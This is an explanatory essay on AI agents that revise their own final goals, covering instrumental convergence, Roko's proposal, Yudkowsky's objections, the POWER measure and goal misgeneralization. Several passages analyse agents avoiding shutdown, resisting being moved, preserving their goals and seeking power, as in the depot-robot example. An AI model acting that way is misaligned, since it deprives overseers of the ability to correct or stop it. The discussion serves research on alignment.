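# Agents Designed to Revise Their Own Ends from What They Learn

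## Ends, means and what it is to revise them

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In most designs, people set the final goal in advance, and the agent learns only how to reach it. Fewer proposals let the agent also change its final goal based on what it has learned, usually by adopting as a goal whatever has proved useful.

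A delivery robot's designers might give it 10 points for each parcel it delivers and nothing for anything else. Over some weeks, the robot learns that it completes its deliveries when it sets out with a full battery, but fails half the time when it sets out with a low one. So it starts charging before each trip, as any competent learning system would. But this robot also has a routine that picks out something the robot has found useful and writes it into the goal. The routine picks staying charged, and from then on the robot also earns a point for every minute it stays charged, whether or not anyone has a parcel to send.

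Delivering parcels was the robot's *terminal goal*, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake (also called an end or a final goal). Staying charged began as an *instrumental goal*, or means, which an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The extra routine *promoted* staying charged, that is, turned it from an instrumental goal into a terminal one. If every customer cancelled for good, a robot with the original goal would have no further reason to charge its battery, but the revised robot would keep charging.

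### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from scores, has more exact words for all this. The *reward* r(s) is the score an agent receives for being in state s now, and it stands for the terminal goal. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy:

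$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s$$

Here E means an average over the ways things might go, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a charged robot takes one step from the dock to the road and another from the road to the customer's door, where the trip ends. The reward is 0 at the dock, 0 on the road and 10 at the door. The value of being at the dock is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, even though the reward there is 0.

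When the robot is at the depot with a low battery, it can set out at once or charge at the dock first. If it sets out at once, it reaches the door two steps later on half its trips, for a value of 0.5 × 0.81 × 10 = 4.05. If it charges first, the parcel always arrives, but one step later, for a value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the robot charges. If a better battery made every direct trip succeed, setting out at once would be worth 8.1, and the robot would skip the dock. Its choice would change because the facts about the battery had changed, while its goal stayed the same.

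A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes or histories by how well they meet the agent's terminal goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), the utility function scores an agent's whole history of actions and observations as a discounted sum of scores for each step. Reward is the special case in which each step's score is a number the agent receives from outside.

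In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use *reward* for a person's terminal goals and *value* for a measure that also includes instrumental goals. (They average reward over the long run instead of discounting it, but this changes only the arithmetic, not the contrast.) Their opening example shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart from a person's choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only the choice cannot know whether to cook more vegetables or look for a healthier ice cream. They use *conflation* for a reward function that mixes reward with value and so rewards means as if they were ends.

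Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats that mixture as a type error. In its model, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. A sister's recovery from pneumonia has utility 1. Giving her penicillin has expected utility 0.9, because she then recovers nine times in ten, while withholding it has expected utility 0.3. Both quantities are numbers, but a strictly typed programming language would reject an expected utility used as a utility. On this account, instrumental value is a shortcut in planning, and a planner should drop it wherever the means stops leading to the end. For example, someone who needs to get into a car to drive to a shop does not tear the door off with a steam shovel. A rule that turns means into ends deliberately treats expected utility as utility, so anyone who proposes one needs to explain why an agent should keep valuing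 a means that no longer serves its original end.

### Learning the means, learning the end, replacing the end

Many apparent changes in an agent's goals leave its end unchanged. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) assumes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it gets new information. Ordinary learning doesn't amount to rewriting oneself either. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, and it may act differently at the same street corner from one week to the next. Everitt and colleagues still count this as a single unchanged policy, because they define a policy as a mapping from the whole history so far to the next action.

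Agents built on language models often write their own task lists, which makes ends and means slightly harder to tell apart. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of Voyager, an agent in the game Minecraft that proposes new goals for itself from what it discovers. Even ambitious goals of this kind are means, not new ends, if the agent chooses them to serve a standing instruction and drops them when they stop serving it.

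An agent can also learn what its end *is*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a number θ that only the human knows. In the paper's office-supplies example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, and only staples if the estimate is below 4/9. A little evidence can therefore reverse the robot's behaviour, but its objective of maximising the reward set by the human's θ stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this. They want a robot that watches someone in the morning to learn that the person wants coffee,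 without coming to want coffee itself.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called such agents value learners. They maximise a utility function they do not know at the start, given an account of what counts as evidence about it. The post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. The drone starts with equal weight on a go-home goal and a go-to-work goal, and it can find out where the customer is for a small penalty. Both destinations are equally good under this initial split goal, so searching would only incur the penalty. The drone searches only if it judges its plans by the utility function it will hold after looking. The post adds that, in Dewey's set-up, a utility function that changes with the agent's history amounts to one larger utility function over histories,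 so in that sense a value learner's end is fixed.

The refinement of values is a nearby case that is harder to classify. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) model an agent that refines its values, which they argue is more than learning facts about the world. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange, and each sees only the options of sharing it or fighting for it. On reflection, they find that the arborist cares about the seeds and the baker about the rind, so one way of sharing suits both. An agent that reflects in this way divides a coarse option into finer ones and values each separately. But London and Mohseni restrict their results to commitments the agent already endorses and makes more precise, and their agents do not expect, before reflecting, that their rankings will shift in any particular direction. Refinement in this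 sense is therefore much closer to discovering an end than to exchanging one end for another.

Replacing the end is different, and from here on *goal revision* means only this. Everitt and colleagues give it a simple formal shape. At each step the agent's action has two parts,

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\, u_{t+1}),$$

where the first is something done in the world and the second is the utility function the agent will use at the next step. An ordinary agent is one that always chooses $u_{t+1} = u_t$. Their example of an agent that does otherwise plays chess through a text interface with a bug in it. Instead of a move, it submits a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, and from then on the game is irrelevant to it. The change can also come from someone else. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which asks how to build agents that accept corrections from their developers, the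 agent's goal is one component of the state of the world, so that a developer can alter it much as anyone might move a chair.

One way to tell discovery from replacement is to ask whether the earlier goal could have been a mistake about something. A robot that makes staples for someone who loves paperclips is wrong about what that person wants. The delivery robot was not wrong about anything before its extra routine ran, because its goal was to deliver parcels and it knew that. Bostrom makes the same distinction for people. We often change our beliefs about what we value, but someone who decides to have a child may expect to acquire a new end. They may not care much about the child, or about children, when they decide, yet foresee that they will come to love the child for its own sake.

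The two also differ in which goal they use to judge plans. The sandwich drone evaluates its choices by the goal it will have. An agent that acts on its present goal while a rule keeps changing that goal may conflict with its later self. Most replacements look like losses when judged by the present goal, which is the basis of the argument that rational agents will try to preserve their goals.

Means can also become ends by accident, without any rule for it in the design. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a maze earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes a key to open. It trains in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key is a good policy. When moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys are useless. Sometimes it spends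 the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory display. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same kind of maze, explains why training did not expose the problem. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves behaves almost like one that values only chests, and it takes a maze with something like 10 keys and 3 chests to tell the two apart.

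Language-model agents show a weaker version of this. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent always fetched a key when a locked door stood in its way, but it also picked up a key with no function in 17% of runs. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model associating keys with progress in games, which need not involve any end. These cases are related to goal revision and provide useful evidence about how promoted means affect behaviour. However, they involve no mechanism designed to change the goal, so there is no such mechanism to adjust or switch off.

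### The parts of a goal-revision rule

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* writes the updating of a goal as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

$$g_{k+1} \leftarrow a_k(\text{history},\, g_k,\, \text{tools}),$$

so that the next goal depends on everything the agent has seen and produced, on its present goal and on the tools it has. This names the inputs and leaves the working parts inside $a_k$. There are four of them, and a designer has to settle each one.

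The rule works on what the agent learns. For the delivery robot, that is a set of estimates, such as 8.1 for the dock. The robot gets these estimates from its own trips, so an unlucky month can give it a mistaken end, and its choice of trips affects the estimates it forms.

The rule must also specify which findings count. It can't simply promote the unrewarded state with the highest value, because a high value may mean only that a reward is near. In the toy example, the road is one step closer to the door than the dock is, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the robot would acquire the end of standing in the road. A sensible rule would need a different criterion, perhaps how much worse deliveries go without the thing, or how many different tasks it helps with.

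A finding that counts must still be written into the goal, and the details matter more than they seem to. The new end may be added to the old one or replace it. It may earn points once per visit or, as with the charged battery, for every minute. It also needs a weight. Somebody chose one point a minute against 10 per parcel, and a different figure would change how the robot behaves.

The last consideration is what can stop the change. The design proposal *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It arranges goals in five layers, from highest to lowest: a safety constitution that nothing may alter, a founding mission, the owner's goal, improvement objectives drawn from experience, and the current task. Lower layers may narrow higher ones but never override them. The agent may adopt an objective from experience by itself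 only if the objective stays within existing goals, adds no permissions, has a measurable test of success, is limited in time or budget, and can be undone. Most of what the agent may adopt by itself is therefore a means in the sense used here, while changing the founding mission, its central end, requires the owner's approval.

### Why the most widely useful means matter

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom allows for exceptions among minds that can modify themselves. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A goal-revision rule ties goals to learning by design, but if the thesis is right, skill at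 finding out what is useful does not guarantee that the resulting ends will be good.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Keeping the robot's battery charged is a simple case of staying in operation. If useful things become ends, these *convergent instrumental goals* are the most likely candidates. The code to one customer's side gate helps with that customer's parcels, while power, money and continued operation help with nearly every task a robot could have, so many different agents will keep finding them useful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that ordinary training would have a similar result,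 because agents are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Its example is acquiring resources, which many tasks require.

Researchers disagree about how well convergence predicts behaviour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by asking what an agent with randomly chosen final goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue. He finds some truth in the claim that power is one of those things. But he proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, and he expects convergence to predict behaviour best where an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power.

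Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that the usefulness of something for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will do so regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

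This is a good objection to inferring what an ordinary agent will do. It has less force against an agent with a promotion rule, since the rule exists to turn what is useful into something the agent pursues. The part about how much an agent would give up for its new end still applies. That amount depends on the weight the rule assigns to the new end and on which old ends the rule leaves in place.

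## Proposals to make useful means into final ends

In 2008 Roko Mijic, who blogs as Roko, proposed that we should adopt the most widely useful means, which he called *Universal Instrumental Values*, as final ends. He hoped to find ends that did not depend on anyone's tastes and to give a firmer basis to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their present limits. Yudkowsky answered him that August in the essay *Invisible Frameworks*, and Roko eventually accepted most of the criticism.

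### Roko's rule

Roko starts with a utility function U, which stands for some idea of what is good in itself, and writes I(U) for whatever is useful for achieving it. Then he varies U. A civilisation that cares only about the number of living people with red hair would want better physics, engineering, economics and communication, which Roko groups together as progress, because progress allows more people to live. A civilisation that cares only about the number of prayers said to Zeus would want the same things. Progress requires knowledge and creativity. Roko adds some kinds of freedom and diversity because nobody can predict where the next creative idea will come from, and people who all think alike have fewer creative ideas. He argues that even a civilisation that wanted only paperclips would need most of these things.

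If I(U) barely changes when U does, there is a common core of means, which Roko's rule turns into terminal goals. Yudkowsky restates the rule as a vote in which whatever a supermajority of agents would do as a means becomes an end. The rule derives a list of ends from a collection of possible agents and the facts about what helps each of them. It does not use the agent's own previous goal, so a red-hair maximiser and a Zeus maximiser that both adopted the rule would finish with the same goals. This appealed to Roko, who thought it made his ends more objective than philosophers' usual lists of health, pleasure, knowledge and so on.

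A reader named Carl objected that agents with opposed goals do not want the same things to happen. If X wants as much suffering as possible and Y wants as much pleasure as possible, both want power, but each wants it for agents like itself. Each might even prefer a world in which agents were less capable overall, if that held back the other side. Roko replied that he meant each agent considered in isolation, which answers the objection but narrows what the rule can output. Having resources is useful to both X and Y, but free and diverse people are useful to a paperclip maximiser only as long as they invent things that it couldn't invent more efficiently itself. The items on Roko's list that sound most like ethics are mostly useful only under conditions like this.

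### Goal system zero and God's utility function

Richard Hollerith, who had been thinking about similar ideas for longer than Roko, called his version *goal system zero*. He compares an agent that wants as many new experiences as possible with one that wants as many gold atoms as possible, and argues that both would start the same way. They would secure electricity and anything else they need to keep running, learn to rewrite their own source code reliably, and improve their model of the world, for example by finding out whether the constants of physics are the same ten billion light years away. They would also look for other agents nearby, work out whether their goals clashed, and negotiate where a fight would leave everyone worse off. Under goal system zero, everyone should do these things as ends in themselves, using whatever space, time, matter and energy they control.

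Hollerith's proposal is a goal, not a rule for changing goals. It turns a list of common means, settled in advance, into one instruction that stays the same whatever the agent learns. He keeps the goal fixed because he thinks nothing counts as evidence for or against an end, so an agent's ends should not grow more complicated as it gathers evidence, the way its factual beliefs do. He also denies that being useful is a good reason to value something for its own sake. He mentions common means because they are the quickest way he knows to explain the goal, but he holds to it for other reasons.

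He says openly that the goal would replace other ends. He values friendship, love, health and his own survival only as means, and he thinks that devoting a billion galaxies to fun would waste them just as much as devoting them to experiments in pain.

Carl also objected that nearly every agent has a reason to avoid being turned into goal system zero, so avoiding it is itself a nearly universal means. Hollerith answered that the same is true of almost any goal, including coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it were better informed. This is a fair answer from Hollerith, who does not argue from usefulness. Roko could not have given it, because a rule that promotes whatever nearly every agent has reason to do would also have to promote avoiding the rule's own output.

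Tim Tyler, who took part in the same discussions, thought both proposals were closely related to what he called *God's utility function*. Richard Dawkins had already used the phrase in biology, in *God's Utility Function*, where he argued that life has no higher purpose than the survival of DNA. Tyler instead infers from the behaviour of living things what quantity they appear to maximise. His answer is entropy. He argues that organisms ultimately reproduce because reproduction is the best way to use up available energy. One critic replied that almost any activity increases entropy, so this is rather like saying that falling objects want to be near large masses. Life also stores energy, in acorns and fossil fuels, instead of using it all up.

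Tyler's function describes behaviour and is not a proposal for agents to change their goals. He thought that agents with long-term goals would tend to seize space and resources before doing much else, to avoid fates such as being eaten by aliens. But he called Roko's further step of turning those means into ends the less sensible part of the idea.

### Derived goals in NARS

Unlike these three, Pei Wang wrote a program, and in it means can become independent of their ends through ordinary reasoning. The program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is a general-purpose reasoner designed to work with too little knowledge and time. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) describes how it handles goals.

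A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. Each goal has a *desire value* that records how strongly the system wants it. If the system wants G and believes that S leads to G, it derives S as a new goal. It calculates the desire value of S from the desire value of G and the strength of the evidence that S leads to G. A delivery robot built this way would derive the goal "the battery is charged" from the goal "the parcel is delivered".

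NARS puts a subgoal S into the same pool as every other goal, including the goal G that S was meant to serve, and all of them compete for processing time. A conventional planner would keep S as a branch under G and delete S when it dropped G. NARS does not check S against G each time it works on S, so S can remain active after G has been achieved or forgotten. The psychologist Gordon Allport described something similar in people and called it functional autonomy. His examples include a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and now longs for the sea itself.

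NARS requires much less than Roko's rule to form a new goal. One believed link to one existing goal is enough, so a means does not have to help many agents or many goals. A derived goal is also less independent than a means fully promoted to a final end, because it loses priority over time unless something renews it, and later evidence can lower its desire value. Roko's rule would form few new goals and has no stated way of removing them.

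### A measure of usefulness across many goals

Roko did not say how to measure usefulness or how to average it over agents. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) did both in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, although they were trying to predict what agents with ordinary goals would do and were not proposing a goal for anyone. They define the POWER of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

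Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions, which corresponds to Roko's collection of possible agents. For each reward function R drawn from 𝒟, V* is the value of s to an agent that follows the best possible policy for R. POWER subtracts the reward at s, which the agent cannot change because it is already there, and averages the result over all the draws. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step.

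Suppose the delivery robot is in a depot, where it can stay indefinitely or leave through one of three doors that lock behind it. One leads to a warehouse, one to a museum and one to a scrapyard, where a worker switches the robot off for good. Each of the four places has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Once the robot leaves the depot, it has only one possible future, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. In the depot it can choose whichever of the four places has the highest reward, so its POWER is the average of the largest of four draws, 4/5.

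A robot with an ordinary goal drawn in this way uses its options by going to whichever place is best for that goal. That place is behind one of the doors three times in four and is the scrapyard one time in four, so most of these robots stay switched on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

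A version of Roko's rule would make POWER itself the robot's reward. The robot would then receive 0.8 per step in the depot and 0.5 per step everywhere else, so it would stay in the depot forever. It would have reason to resist anyone who tried to push it through a door, and to build more doors, since a fourth would raise the depot's POWER to 5/6. It would seek options and control as competently as any power-seeking agent in the literature, but it would never walk through any of the doors or use its power for anything else.

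### How much really converges

The output of Roko's rule depends on how many means are widely useful, and philosophers have become more doubtful since 2008 that many are. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow, like Thorstad, separates the claim that power or resources would be useful to *have* from the claim that they would be rational to *pursue*, since pursuing them takes time and may fail.

The two claims lead to different versions of Roko's rule, and Roko seems not to have noticed that he had to choose between them. In the depot, POWER, which measures what is useful to have, favours staying, while a vote on what agents would do favours leaving by three to one.

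Gallow then asks what a rational agent would be likely to do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. No act in such a choice is therefore favoured by every possible desire, though the agent may still be more likely to choose one than the other. He finds three such tendencies: the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

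If Gallow is right, the rule would produce far fewer final ends than Roko lists. An agent using it would not come to value progress, knowledge or creativity, only certainty, unchanging desires and open choices. Even these may fail Roko's test, which requires a supermajority, because Gallow shows only that their odds are better than even. An agent that came to value unchanging desires for their own sake would also have a new reason to switch the rule off.

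In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin challenges an earlier step. Any argument for convergence needs an account of what it is for an action to advance a goal. He considers two accounts from the philosophical literature, one based on raising the probability that the goal is achieved and the other on how well the action fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusions people draw from convergence. A promotion rule needs the same kind of account, since someone has to define "useful". POWER supplies one by assuming that the agent will make perfect use of whatever options it has. This assumption is generous for real agents. Gallow points out that more options take longer to think about, and that having more options than your neighbours can make them resent you.

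### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's essay begins by conceding to Roko that, given some weighting over possible minds, a supermajority would probably press a button that gave them free energy. No action is literally universal, because for any button there is a possible mind whose utility function favors not pressing it. Yudkowsky grants that the rule could still produce a list of actions most minds would take, but argues that those actions would make bad ends.

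Yudkowsky's main example is driving. People drive to buy chocolate or to get to dinner parties, and nearly every intelligent agent will find it useful to travel. By Roko's rule, travel therefore becomes an end, and the agent drives around even without a destination. Yudkowsky suspects that Roko missed this because he only thought of means that humans find attractive, such as creativity. Roko had not written down a procedure beforehand that would exclude driving, so he would have to feel uncomfortable about it first and look for a reason afterwards. In the comments, a reader suggested a harsher example, destroying every agent whose goals might differ from yours. Tyler replied that this usually takes far too many resources to be a good means. That may well be true, but then whether the rule leads to decent behavior depends on how many resources war takes.

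A defender can answer the charge of picking favourites. POWER is a procedure specified in advance, and once 𝒟 is fixed, nobody's taste affects the calculation. But the resulting robot waits in a depot forever, which is as pointless as driving with no destination. A strict procedure therefore makes Yudkowsky's example more convincing. Keeping some of the old ends would help more. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone who values a sister's life for its own sake would still withhold the penicillin if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Similarly, an agent that valued driving alongside other things would stop when driving interfered too much with them. Roko, however, wanted *all* our terminal goals to come from the rule, which would leave no other ends to restrain the agent.

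Yudkowsky also says that promotion counts expected utility twice. An agent already charges its battery because charging leads to deliveries. If it gets utility for charging as well, it in effect counts the same deliveries once as an end and again through their means, and it will charge more than the deliveries justify. This is a good objection to a rule that *adds* promoted means to the old goal, as the delivery robot's rule did. It doesn't quite fit Roko's own version, which removes the old goal and so leaves nothing to count twice. The problem there is the loss of purpose shown in the driving example.

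The next objection is that the count isn't objective, because the answer to "How many agents do X?" depends on how someone weights the possible agents and defines X. Yudkowsky mentions this and then sets it aside, but the problem is more serious than he suggests. In the depot vote, "leave" wins by three to one if it counts as one action, but if each door counts separately, the four options get a quarter of the vote each and there is no supermajority.

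POWER has the same weakness. Suppose one locked road leads to a choice of two sites and another leads to a single site. With even draws, the first road has POWER 2/3 and the second 1/2. If the mapmaker divides the single site into three rooms, each with its own reward, the second road's POWER rises to 3/4, which is more than the first's. The second road also has more POWER if 𝒟 favours agents that like the single site, say with rewards there between 0.8 and 1. Some comparisons hold for any choice of 𝒟. The depot never has less POWER than a place behind one of its doors, because a robot in the depot can always go through that door. Turner and colleagues reduce the dependence on 𝒟 further by asking what holds for most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. But the weighting still matters whenever an agent must give up one set of options for another, which is most of the time. The problem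 is worse if some of the agents being counted use Roko's rule themselves, since their ends then depend on a count that includes them.

Yudkowsky's last objection is that even if all this were settled and "most agents do X" were a plain fact, it would give an agent no reason to change its ends unless the agent was already built to respond to it. A paperclip maximiser can agree that most agents find travel useful and go on wanting only paperclips. He compares Roko with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care about heaps of pebbles whose number is prime. If they learn that 13 times 7 is 91, they will give up on heaps of 91. The argument is decisive for them and rests on an objective fact, but that fact matters only to someone who cares about primes. Roko could see this about the Pebblesorters but missed that his own argument also depended on a framework. According to the summary in *[SEQ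 RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, whenever people consider changing their morals, they use the standards for judging morals that they already have. And if objectivity only requires a question with a definite answer, health is as good a candidate for an end as travel, because "how much health is there in this region?" has a definite answer too.

This last argument defeats the claim that usefulness obliges every agent to adopt new ends, but it does not show that a goal-revision rule can't work. If a designer installs such a rule, the agent will change its goals in response to the fact that most agents do X. The designer just can't cite the rule's objectivity as the reason for installing it. The argument also leaves open the possibility, defended by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, that greater understanding could lead an agent to revise its ends without such a rule.

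### Roko's replies

Roko first objected to the standard he thought Yudkowsky was using. He reconstructed it in terms of Turing machines, which are idealised computers. On this reading, a moral theory is objectively right only if every possible machine outputs "yes, I agree" when given it. But some machine outputs "I disagree" to everything, so no theory is objectively right. Roko thought this was a poor definition, since a single machine could defeat it. He proposed that facts about the world might still single out some sets of ends as special, and suggested calling these "objectively canonical" instead of "right". His complaint about the definition is reasonable, but his proposal doesn't rule out the Pebblesorters' ends, since prime numbers are about as canonical as anything.

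Roko also thought it would be far too dangerous to base the goals of a *seed AI*, a program meant to improve itself into something far more capable, on any brand-new philosophical idea, including his own. For a seed AI, he favoured encoding the values people already have, for example through CEV. He intended Universal Instrumental Values for working out what transhumanists believe, which he thought might matter if technology changed the world slowly and without AI.

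After what he described as a long time thinking, Roko concluded that the criticism was largely correct. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which a person can reject like any other. He now considered "objective morality" nonsense. He thought someone could probably rescue the notion of objectively canonical ends, but he no longer saw why anyone would care. He still found the exercise useful because it had given a definite form to a theme in transhumanist thought that he called techno-worship, so Yudkowsky's criticism of his rule applied to that theme too.

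## Arguments that a rational agent may revise its ends

Yudkowsky told Roko that learning what is useful gives an agent no reason to change its ends unless someone has already built it to respond that way. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) describes a more general form of this problem, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the goal must have failed to meet some standard, and meeting that standard was the agent's final goal all along. If the agent has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. So it seems that no agent can learn a final goal.

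People seem to revise their ends. Ebenezer Scrooge stops caring about money and starts caring about good company, and most readers think his values have changed for the better. One could object that Scrooge always wanted happiness and only found a better way to get it. Petersen replies, following Aristotle, that a goal as vague as happiness determines very little until someone works out what it consists of.

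### Reasons people have for changing their ends

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that nobody can judge an end properly before considering what reaching it requires and what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is waiting on the far side. By the time she has worked out how to cross, she no longer thinks the lake is worth reaching.

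A sceptic can reply that her ends never changed, because she always wanted to stay unhurt more than she wanted to reach the lake. Dewey accepted that deliberation always takes some likings for granted, though a person can question them on another occasion. A better example for Dewey is a man who usually cares most about price and durability, and who needs a suit for interviews that may get him a much better-paid job. He can't simply apply his usual priorities, because they fit a life he hopes to leave. He has to decide afresh how much style matters, and in doing so he may come to like it more than before. Dewey's test of the new priorities is whether they solve the problem that made the man stop and think, with side effects he can accept, and Dewey treats every answer as provisional.

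*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008, first published in 1994) gives a more exact account of how someone can have a reason to adopt a final end. In its example, Kate is a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career, and she chooses surgery. If she wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she loses her reason when she stops caring about prestige. But she may come to pursue surgery for its own sake. She no longer pursues her old wish to settle on a career, because she has achieved it, and her work no longer depends on it. Schmidtz calls the wish to settle on a career a *maieutic end* (from the Greek for midwifery), an end that a person achieves by acquiring other ends.

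This suggests a way out of Hume's dilemma, because Kate's reason for choosing the end is different from her reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz similarly says that developing his love of writing may have helped him get a job at a research university, but that it would be odd to conclude he couldn't still want to write after he retires. This is promotion in the sense used here, and it is done for a good reason.

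Schmidtz judges a new end by how much it gives a person to live for. Kate also enjoys jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, whereas surgery uses her talents. Bob wants to be high on drugs, which would make him less able to pursue goals and less inclined to care about them. Satisfaction with an end is not enough. A chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has withered his ability to care about anything else. The same caution applies to artificial agents, because one that judges its new goal by that goal will usually approve of it.

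In Schmidtz's fullest model, survival starts as an end that biology gives us. Bare survival doesn't hold our commitment for long, so we look for things to live for, and survival then becomes valuable as a means to them. A rule that promotes convergent means to ends would do the reverse, turning continued operation from a means into an end.

Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, discusses attention to pleasure as a way to find out what is desirable in itself, and his later book *Practical Induction* develops the idea that people learn from experience what to want. Someone might take a hospital job for the money, notice how much they enjoy the work, and conclude that it is worth doing for its own sake. Millgram also argues that learning what our desires are really for can show that they conflict, so that reason requires us to change them. His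 argument about pleasure is hard to apply to a reinforcement learner, because the nearest thing it has to pleasure is reward, which already stands for its terminal goal. If the delivery robot gets no reward for charging, it has no separate experience from which it could learn that charging is good in itself.

### Totschnig's argument from a changing world model

The usual case against goal revision in machines is that the change looks like a loss by the agent's present goal, so a rational agent never makes it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the *finality argument*. He concedes that two obvious objections to it are inconclusive. People do change their ends, but perhaps only because evolution left them with a muddle of drives and no truly final goal. And a refusal ever to reconsider looks unintelligent to us, but an artificial mind might regard it as consistency. His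 own argument has five steps:

1. An agent with general intelligence learns about the world as a whole, including itself.
2. It understands its goal through its beliefs about the world.
3. So a large enough change in its beliefs can change what it takes the goal to mean.
4. It also understands what goals are, and knows that a goal has a claim on it only if some value supports that goal.
5. So it will keep its goal only if the goal is valid by the values it recognises.

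Steps 2 and 3 are convincing. Suppose an agent has to make as many paperclips as possible. It must decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If it decides that the object doesn't count, it won't fill the universe with such objects. More technical definitions don't remove the difficulty. Physicists define even the metre in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, and these terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. Someone given an old instruction about "vital force" today would have to choose between what its writers meant and what they would have meant had they known modern science.

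But in most changes of this kind, the agent learns something about its end without replacing it. If the delivery robot learns that thieves take parcels from doorsteps, it may stop counting a parcel on a doorstep as delivered, but its goal is still to deliver parcels. Totschnig accepts that the goal may keep its name, but argues that nobody can predict how a very advanced agent will interpret it, so for practical purposes the agent decides its own goal. This is a good reason to doubt that designers can control such an agent by wording its goal carefully, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to adopt staying charged as an end.

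Steps 4 and 5 would allow an agent to really replace its goal, but they are weaker. A paperclip maximiser could understand everything philosophers know about goals, agree that no value supports its goal, and go on making paperclips. Step 5 follows only if the agent also cares whether its goal has support. Totschnig considers four views of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution, or the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal under any of these views, but in each case he assumes that the agent will act on the values it finds.

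He concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, and that we also can't hope to control a powerful AI. These conclusions are in tension, because if nobody can predict what an advanced agent will come to value, we can't rule out that it will value something as bad as paperclips.

### Goals in real agent programs

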